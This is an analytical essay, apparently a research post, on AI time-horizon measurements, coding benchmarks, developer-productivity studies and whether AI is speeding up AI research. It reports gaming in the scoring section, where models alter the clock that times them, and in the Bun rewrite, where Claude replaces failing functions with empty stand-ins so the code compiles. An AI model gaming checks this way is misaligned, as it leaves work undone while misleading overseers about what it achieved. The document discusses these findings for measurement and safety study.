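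The shallow curve makes this worse. With β at 0.41, raising a model's success rate on tasks of a given length from 50% to 55% lengthens its horizon by about 40%. A couple of faulty or unusually easy tasks could make that difference. This is partly why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy Lee reports that David Rein of METR has urged readers to take the warnings about noise literally. Lee concludes that nobody can yet tell whether the acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

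Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also objects to the human times, arguing that METR relies on a tiny, biased sample of testers drawn from its own circles, and that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He is right that the sample is a weakness, but it affects the height of the line much more than its slope. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same.

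The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this with METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times and for failed attempts. Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look too short, since people who gave up might have needed many more hours. Counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between testers raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

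A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the middle rate, which is fairly reassuring for someone forecasting a date. An error that grows with task length would be a bigger problem. For instance, if METR's estimates for the longest tasks are too high, recent models look better than they are and the line becomes too steep. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its better testers. If it did, the long tasks would look too short and recent progress too slow.

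### How to score cheating

A model sometimes passes a test without doing the work. If the task is to make a program run faster, the model may instead alter the clock that times it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR has to decide whether to count such a run as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out.

How METR counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, even if the model's behavior is the same. Suppose that on every 16-hour task a model succeeds honestly in three of its six runs, cheats in two and fails in one. If METR counts cheating as failure, the model succeeds half the time and its horizon is 16 hours. If METR leaves out the runs with cheating, the success rate is 75% and, with Opus 4.5's slope, the horizon is about 100 hours. If METR counts cheating as success, the rate is 83% and the horizon is about 250 hours.

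When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it changed or removed some tasks because models could too easily cheat on them. It also uses keyword searches and language models to find suspicious runs for its staff to review. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for anyone who wants the work done, since a model that cheats on a task to speed up a program leaves the program as slow as before. But it may understate a model's abilities, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. People worried about dangerous capabilities therefore have good reason to look also at the higher values that count cheating as success.

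### Which stretch of the past to extend

The 89-day rate comes from a short and perhaps unusual period. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones with far less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

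GPT-4 was at 3.5 minutes in 2023, and by Lee's round figures OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024. So some of the progress that makes 2024 look so fast was easy, but that can't explain all of the speed. Going from o1's 40 minutes to Mythos Preview's 16 hours took about 4.6 doublings in 15 months, or just over three months each. Those models were already past the point where doublings were easy, although METR also found them the hardest to measure.

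Past measurements also don't settle what shape the curve will take. METR compared several shapes in March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. Many technologies instead follow an S-curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off. METR says it has seen no sign of slowing, but it also points out that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and that small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Its measurements therefore can't rule out that progress will level off. If part of the recent speed came from rapidly raising spending on reinforcement learning, the training by trial and error that works so well for code, growth may slow once that spending can no longer grow faster than the rest of the budget.

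Others expect growth to become faster than exponential. Todd reports a popular argument that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its own errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should also be able to do tasks of several months. One of his readers replied that this isn't true of people, since a junior developer who can finish a feature in a few weeks is still far from being able to lead a project with a million lines of code. In the spring, Todd thought the signs of acceleration might come from a single unusual model. He had proposed watching whether Mythos Preview reached six hours at 80%, as an Anthropic index suggested it would, but Naam gives a figure of four hours.

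### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's paper lists several ways in which these tasks differ from real jobs. A computer can score all of them, none involve interacting with other people or agents, few require the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and few punish a single mistake. Marcus's more basic objection is that the time a person needs for a task is the wrong measure of how hard it is for a machine. For example, a computer can almost instantly do a long division with hundred-digit numbers that would take a person hours.

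METR responds that, in practice, the time a task takes humans predicts a model's success well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together, as long tasks require, than with single steps. METR excludes work that is long only because it is repetitive, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But it accepts that messiness matters. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

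For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its employees considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. These findings suggest that the spread from coding to most intellectual work (premise 4) will be slower where the job is to decide what is worth doing.

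There is also some evidence for premise 4. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR used benchmarks from other fields, including mathematics, robotics, self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Models were mostly improving at rates similar to the seven-month doubling in software, but from very different levels. The data were also often weaker than METR's own.

Naam compares the chart with what happens inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Using a general index of AI capability, he estimates that the same models' task lengths on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap is expected, because METR's testers lack the context that a company's own staff have, which METR thought could make up to a tenfold difference.

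A gap of 33 times is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at the middle rate if performance on real work is doubling as well. Naam says it isn't, at least at 80% success. OpenAI reported in November that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

METR's formula shows how both can be right. With three and six hours as rough midpoints, OpenAI's percentages imply a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and more than two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon, however, would have grown only from about 13 minutes to about 17. The calculation is crude, because two percentages are barely enough to draw a curve and the 80% values lie well below the task lengths they cover. But it fits what Naam found, and it conflicts with METR's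 expectation that horizons at higher reliability will follow much the same trend. This suggests that in 2026 OpenAI's agents became much more likely to finish long research tasks some of the time, but the length of task they could finish reliably hardly grew.

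## From benchmark scores to working software

An agent completes a benchmark task by producing code that passes some tests. Before that code is useful to the public, someone has to accept it into a real program, a company has to release the program, and people have to want it. Premise 2 of the argument is that test results carry over to real software work. Researchers have measured most of the steps between passing tests and public use, and AI's gains shrink at nearly every one.

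### How a bug report becomes a test

SWE-bench was the standard test of AI programmers for about two years. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each project has a *repository* that holds its code. A user who finds a bug opens an *issue* describing it. A programmer with a fix submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that others can review before someone merges it into the program.

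The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after the human fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 problems.

The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its fix must pass the tests that the human fix made pass, along with others (a median of 51) that check whether it has broken anything else. If any test fails, the model gets no credit. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the human fix changes about 33 of them, so much of the difficulty is in finding the code to change.

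Claude 2, the best model in October 2023, solved 1.96% of the problems. The researchers used a keyword search to choose which files to show it, and these were often the wrong ones. When they gave it the files that the human had edited, it solved 4.8%. Unlike Claude 2 in this test, today's coding agents can look around the repository themselves, so some of the later rise in scores probably came from giving models better tools.

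In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of the problems and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the top score on this cleaner set was 80.9%.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop using the test. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws. In one problem, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a model that fixes the bug but gives its function a different name fails.

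The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% left almost no room to measure further improvement.

OpenAI also found signs that models had trained on the answers, which are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting not specified in the issue, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each reproduced details of some fixes, in places word for word. Leaked answers raise models' scores while faulty tests lower them, and nobody knows the net effect.

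OpenAI told developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder test with longer tasks, but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on the test's 731 public tasks in eight months, but that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If so, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one. Some broken tasks have such weak tests that an incomplete fix passes; engineers judged that 9.4% of all tasks have this problem. Lucky guesses or leaked answers could explain the other passes on broken tasks.

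Still, the long rise in scores is at least partly real, since METR's tasks, which it built and checked separately, show rapid progress over the same years. But given the audits, we can't read much into the last 10 or 20 points, or into one model's small lead over another.

Code can pass a benchmark's tests without cheating and still not be good enough to merge. METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers would not merge many of the pull requests that pass SWE-bench. The tests check what the code does, but maintainers also care whether it is readable, whether it duplicates existing code, and whether it will make later changes harder.

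### Does AI make programmers faster?

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to test whether AI speeds up experienced developers. Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own speed-up, including the ones AI companies run on their staff.

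The result is out of date because models have improved so much, but it still bears on premise 2. The best models of that time had a time horizon of about an hour, yet they slowed down people who knew their projects well.

METR then began a follow-up study with newer models. Its data suggest that these models do speed developers up materially, but METR now considers the trial's method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they did not want to risk having to work without it.

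Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten jobs of four hours each. AI would cut five of them to one hour each and make no difference to the others. If she submits only the five that AI can't help with to the trial, it will show no effect, although AI could have saved her 15 of her 40 hours.

Many developers also run several agents at once. If our programmer has three agents working on three jobs, each job may still take four hours, but she finishes all three in an afternoon. A trial that times each job separately would miss this. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the one measured in its raw data, so it is fairly credible that there was a speed-up, though its size remains uncertain.

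AI's effect on total output was small at first. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in over 30 million changes on GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' output of code by only 3.6%.

### A company that set out to double its output

Much larger gains came later at an unnamed business software firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm paid for as much AI as its developers wanted to use.

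By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. To isolate the part due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's change after starting to use it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46. Two stricter methods put the average increase at 14–18%, and one of those results was not statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods are too strict because they treat the company-wide surge of early 2026 as a change that would have happened without AI, when AI probably caused much of it.

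Developers can game a target like this by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make gaming unlikely, but they don't show that the extra code was useful, as the researchers acknowledge. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance. The smaller gain in older repositories fits METR's trial, whose developers worked on mature projects. Results from the software industry's newest products may therefore not apply to banks, hospitals and government offices, which run on old code.

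### Reviewers can't keep up

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier volume, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had twice as many to deal with. The firm coped mainly by letting AI do the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
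| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number of unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold.

This caused no visible collapse in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and the share of pull requests that got merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as roughly stable, but the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Neither measure is very reassuring, because merging depends on reviewers, who were now checking less, and people reverse a change only when something goes wrong soon enough for them to connect it with that change.

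Similar pressure shows up in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few very active people probably account for it. The paper also looks at "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Their review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

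If AI reviewers catch as many faults as people do, having them review all code would remove the review bottleneck and preserve most of the gain from AI coding. But people also learn how a program works by reviewing it, and someone will need that knowledge when the program fails.

### From code to releases

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured AI's effect at six stages, from lines of code to finished releases, among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who was active on the same date a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds up the effects of all three kinds of tool.

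| What they counted | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | about +290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
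| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | about +30% |

The 180% for commits is an average of individual percentages, so someone who went from one commit a week to three counts as much as a full-time professional. For the most active quarter of developers, the three effects add up to only about 90%. The 30% for releases also leaves out agents working alone, since they cannot publish releases. The gap between commits and releases is therefore smaller than "180% against 30%", but still large.

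A developer is likely to try a new tool as a busy period begins, which could make any tool seem to increase output. To test for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Commits rose by 23% in the long run after developers adopted Docker, which packages software, and did not rise after they bought a GitHub subscription. Busy periods can therefore explain only a small part of AI's effect on coding.

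#### Why more code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the narrowing with a *weak-link* model. At each stage, someone has to combine what arrives from the stage before with human effort, and extra material is a poor substitute for effort. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A high σ means that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and a σ near zero means that it can't. The researchers' best fit was 0.25. In the simplest version of such a model, with human effort unchanged, a stage's output is

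output = (0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here *x* is the amount of material arriving, as a multiple of the earlier amount. The −3 comes from (σ − 1)/σ, and 0.75 is the researchers' estimate of how much the incoming material counts at each stage.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Substituting that for *x* in the formula gives 1.55 times as many files, close to the observed 1.51. Feeding each result into the next stage gives 1.09 times as many releases, against 1.10 in the data. If AI wrote an unlimited amount of code, the 0.75 term would vanish, the number of files would rise to only 1.59 times its old level, and releases would still end up at 1.09 times theirs. In this model, autocomplete had already delivered nearly everything that writing code faster can deliver.

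Releases rose by 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is more than extra code alone could achieve under the formula, so agents must also be helping with later stages, such as testing a change and preparing the pull request. The authors expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of these stages. That seems right to me, although the formula also implies that the stages people still do will matter more and more.

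Some of the work of making software isn't programming. Suppose a small company makes an app for booking tennis courts, and its two developers can now build a feature in a day instead of a week. They still have to find out whether clubs want a waiting list or online payments, test the feature on old phones, wait for the app store's approval, and avoid annoying people who liked the app as it was. If they ship five times as many features, their customers may well use the app less.

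Demand also sets a limit. Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose, sharply on Apple's store, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be bad, or users may need longer to find them; the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, such as a hospital's scheduling program. Such a tool can be valuable with forty users, so the marketplace data may miss some of the best uses of code that is easier to produce.

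#### Practice or better models?

He et al. and Demirer et al. disagree about why the gains grow. He et al. found that developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and had doubled after nine months, which suggests that people need time to learn. Demirer et al. attribute the growth to the models. They followed the earliest adopters of Claude Code, whose gains declined, leveled off, and then jumped when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025.

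How long firms have to adjust depends on whether the gains come from better models, which would help every company that already uses agents within weeks of a release, or from practice, which would take each company most of a year. He and colleagues tried to separate the two causes but could not. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

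### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026 one engineer, working with Claude, translated all of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun, which Jarred Sumner created, has over 22 million downloads a month and consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Programmers using Zig must free memory themselves after use, and mistakes with this kept causing crashes in Bun. Rust prevents many such mistakes automatically.

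*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner first spent about three hours working out rules for the translation with Claude, and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Then he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust code and two others, shown only the result, looked for mistakes. None of the code worked at first. The copies fixed about 16,000 errors that kept it from compiling, and then the failing tests, until every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

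The AI cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and says the company would never have spared them. He is not a neutral source, since he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a then-unreleased Claude model. But the program is in wide use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, looked inside his copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files from the new Bun.

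Conditions for this project were close to ideal. Every question about what the new program should do could be answered by checking the old one, so nobody had to ask customers. Bun's tests, which made over a million checks, worked on both versions because they were written in a third language. Sumner knew the code intimately and wanted a line-by-line translation with no new features.

He also had to keep watching Claude. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which satisfied the instruction but would have left Bun useless. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and Claude stopped doing this within a few hours.

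By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the translation introduced, and the team had fixed them all. One came from a line that looks the same in both languages. Zig always runs it, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users get, so the fault did not appear in the test version. But the new release also fixed 128 bugs in the old one and cut the memory needed for one job from 6.7 gigabytes to about 0.6.

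Bun is strong evidence that agents can do very large jobs when a computer can check the result. Such jobs are more common than they may seem, since companies have many old programs they want to move to a newer language. Bun is much weaker evidence about work like the tennis app, where the hard part is knowing what to build.

### Looking after the code

Most of the cost of a program comes after someone has written it, when others spend years correcting and extending it. Agents have not been in wide use long enough for anyone to know how easy their code is to maintain over that time.

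The early studies disagree. He and colleagues cite one in which open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, sped up at first but grew more complicated in the long term. In other studies they cite, code written by agents needed more rewriting later, and a shrinking group of experienced people had to maintain it. But in a controlled experiment they cite, programmers extending code written with AI's help found it no harder to work with. At their own company, pull requests that fix bugs grew 2.6 times per developer, and those that add features grew 2.1 times. AI may have been clearing up old faults or creating new ones, and the records are not enough to tell which.

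*AI enthusiasts are in a race against time* (Majors, 2026) suggests why people in the same office can hold opposite views on this. Majors, an experienced engineer, thinks the gains and the damage are both real but fall on different people. In her illustration, which combines several talks she has heard, someone uses AI to rewrite a system in three weeks and gives a talk about it, while his colleagues spend months cleaning up and may never tell him. She warns that a team which ships code faster than its engineers can read it ends up with systems that nobody understands. If she is right, managers will tend to learn about the damage late, after they have heard about the gains.

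### How much of premise 2 survives

Premise 2 is true in the sense that coding agents have become better at real work as their test results have improved. Between early 2025 and early 2026, METR's evidence on experienced developers moved from a slowdown with AI to a speed-up, while time horizons grew from about an hour to many hours. These changes count against the 2025 claim that coding agents were only good at tests.

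But a benchmark score can't be converted into an amount of useful work. Horizons grew more than tenfold in that time, while the most favourable company study found that output at most doubled, measured by the number of pull requests rather than their value. How much of the improvement in scores leads to more useful work depends on whether someone can easily check the result, how old the code is, and how many people have to agree before anyone benefits. Nearly all of it does for a job like Bun, but close to none may for a new app in a crowded market.

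The data in these studies also predate several of the strongest models of 2026. Demirer's data on agents end in December 2025, and He's data end in April 2026. The present gains are probably larger than the published ones, but they would have to be far larger to match the growth in test scores.

Finally, the gap between benchmark scores and working software comes mostly from review, maintenance and the search for customers, all of which someone attacking a hospital's network can skip.

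## Whether AI that codes speeds up AI research

Premise 3 of the argument is that AI that codes speeds up AI research. An AI laboratory, like an attacker, doesn't need to find customers for much of its code, because it uses that code itself. If an agent makes a training program run faster, the laboratory benefits the same day. At the extreme, this speedup becomes *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round of improvement.

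### One turn of the loop

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if it saw the easier problems first. To test this, she needs code that sorts the problems and feeds them to the training program in order. Then she trains two small models, one on sorted problems and one on shuffled ones, using chips she shares with the rest of the company. The chips may be busy until Thursday, and training takes two days whether she or an AI wrote the code.

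She then tests both models and checks that the difference comes from the sorting, not luck or a bug. Some tricks that help small models fail on large ones, so she repeats the experiment at a larger size. If the model still improves, her colleagues use the sorting when they train the company's next model. That model is a better coding agent than the last one, and it helps her with her next idea.

A coding agent directly speeds up writing code. It can also watch an experiment overnight, restart it after a crash and draft the analysis. It can't make the chips faster, although it may write programs that use them more efficiently. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned in September that tasks which are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and that computing power could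 matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

If AI speeds up only part of the work, the overall gain is

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the total time that the faster part used to take, and *s* is how many times faster that part has become. This formula is called Amdahl's law. If a project has two weeks of coding and two weeks of waiting for experiments, *p* is one half. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 2.2 weeks instead of four, a speed-up of 1.8. If coding takes no time, the project still takes two weeks, a speed-up of 2.

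Once coding is ten times as fast, it takes up only 9% of the project's time, so even a perfect coding agent would add only another 10% to the project's speed. For a much larger speed-up, AI has to speed up other parts of the work too. Making 90% of the work ten times as fast, for example, would make the whole project 5.3 times as fast.

The formula assumes that the team needs exactly the same experiments as before. But when code is cheap, people can change how they work. The researcher could have an agent rewrite the training program so that each experiment needs half as many chips, or run twenty tiny tests and drop the worst ideas before she books any large machine. Code then substitutes for computing power. How far it can do so depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues put at 0.25 for ordinary software development. The formula becomes

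overall speed-up = ((1 − p) + p × s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

With σ at zero, this is the same as the first formula. As σ approaches 1, it becomes *s* to the power *p*. For the project that was half coding, it gives:

| σ | Coding ten times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |

People who agree on how good AI is at coding can therefore still disagree widely about how it will affect research. Those who think large experiments are irreplaceable expect the gains to stop soon, while those who think clever code can replace most of them expect the gains to continue.

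### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much code as they did before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, since it counts quantity and ignores quality. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that if each line were as good and as concise as before, then under standard economic assumptions, every model he used implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output.

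Such a result can arise when σ = 1, for example. Researchers then keep spending the same share of their time on coding, so eight times as much code means that coding has become eight times as fast. If coding was a share *p* of their work, their total output rises by a factor of 8 to the power *p*, which is 2 if that share was a third and 2.8 if it was half. The increase is larger when σ = 0. Every research project then needs a fixed amount of code, so researchers would use eight times as much only if they were finishing eight times as many projects.

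The assumption about code quality is the weak point. If half of the lines are padding, useful code has grown only fourfold, and researchers who spent a third of their time coding are only 1.6 times as productive. AI does tend to write longer code for the same job, as the last section described. Kwa warns that the conclusion is his own, that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.

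His estimate also covers only the researchers' output. If they get twice as much done with the same number of chips, AI progress as a whole speeds up by less than a factor of two.

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says this would be a reason to radically shorten timelines if it were true, but asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering. There is reason to be wary, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

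### One score from many benchmarks

Instead of asking researchers how fast they are, one can check whether their models are improving faster. No single benchmark is enough for this, because a test that is hard for this year's models is hopeless for those of three years ago. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, therefore combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assigns each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and chooses the values that best fit

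expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

METR uses the same kind of curve for its time horizons, but with task length instead of difficulty. Not every model has to be run on every benchmark. If old and intermediate models have been run on one benchmark, and intermediate and new models have been run on another, the intermediate models link the two benchmarks.

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A model with 150 points isn't "20% more capable" than one with 125. People who study acceleration therefore compare points gained per year. By Epoch's figures, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

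Epoch AI found that progress on this index and several other measures clearly accelerated, seemingly starting with the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It cautioned that the same speed-up may not have occurred on tasks whose results are hard to verify. The earlier acceleration complicates the case for premise 3, because progress sped up after people found a better way to train models, apparently without AI having to do much of the research. A faster rise in the index is therefore not enough to show that AI is speeding up AI research.

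### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic uses its own version of the index, and in 2026 it let outsiders examine the data behind it. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's list, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw unreleased models' scores, records of computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, spending on agents, and documents about research agents had done on their own. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

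METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Some press reports conflate this wider range with the confidence interval, which is a statistical result about the index.

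The evidence for a lasting acceleration comes largely from models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that from the released models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The newest models also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

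#### How much of it was AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Taken at face value, the two estimates imply that AI has a smaller effect than the headline suggests. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then multiply Anthropic's progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

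That is far from what Anthropic's employees believe. In informal polls on the company's Slack, those with the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. Under the bottleneck formula, if AI made people 12 times as fast at 45% of the work that limits progress and no faster at the rest, overall progress would be only 1.7 times as fast.

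The interviews are consistent with AI assisting researchers quickly while other parts of the research remain slow. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people and less by working alone, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR gives reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks that are easy to verify, Anthropic may have improved for reasons unrelated to AI, and its pace between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look faster. On the other hand, some growth rates appear to have risen again recently, and the index has at times grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its understanding of the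 bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

#### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses at the top that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, but it could not publish the evidence itself. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

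Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried in full. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable safety argument, but withholding the causes also protects Anthropic's trade secrets.

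METR relies on the companies it examines to give it access, and those companies choose their own examiners. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that experts thought this threatened evaluators' independence, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

METR is unlikely to have been trying to please Anthropic, since it criticised the company's risk report on the same day. People who study the dangers of fast AI progress may be too ready to find it, but according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes this bias less likely. The redactions are the more serious problem. Although anyone can debate the trend in the index, few people outside the two organisations can properly test the claim that AI caused 80% of the change.

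### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic has rules about how much AI can speed up research before the company must treat it as a new level of risk. It discusses them in its risk reports, two of which METR has reviewed.

In May 2026 METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR considered its sample and questions too weak to show much about risk. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of the research. A company that watches only for full automation may therefore notice a dangerous acceleration too late.

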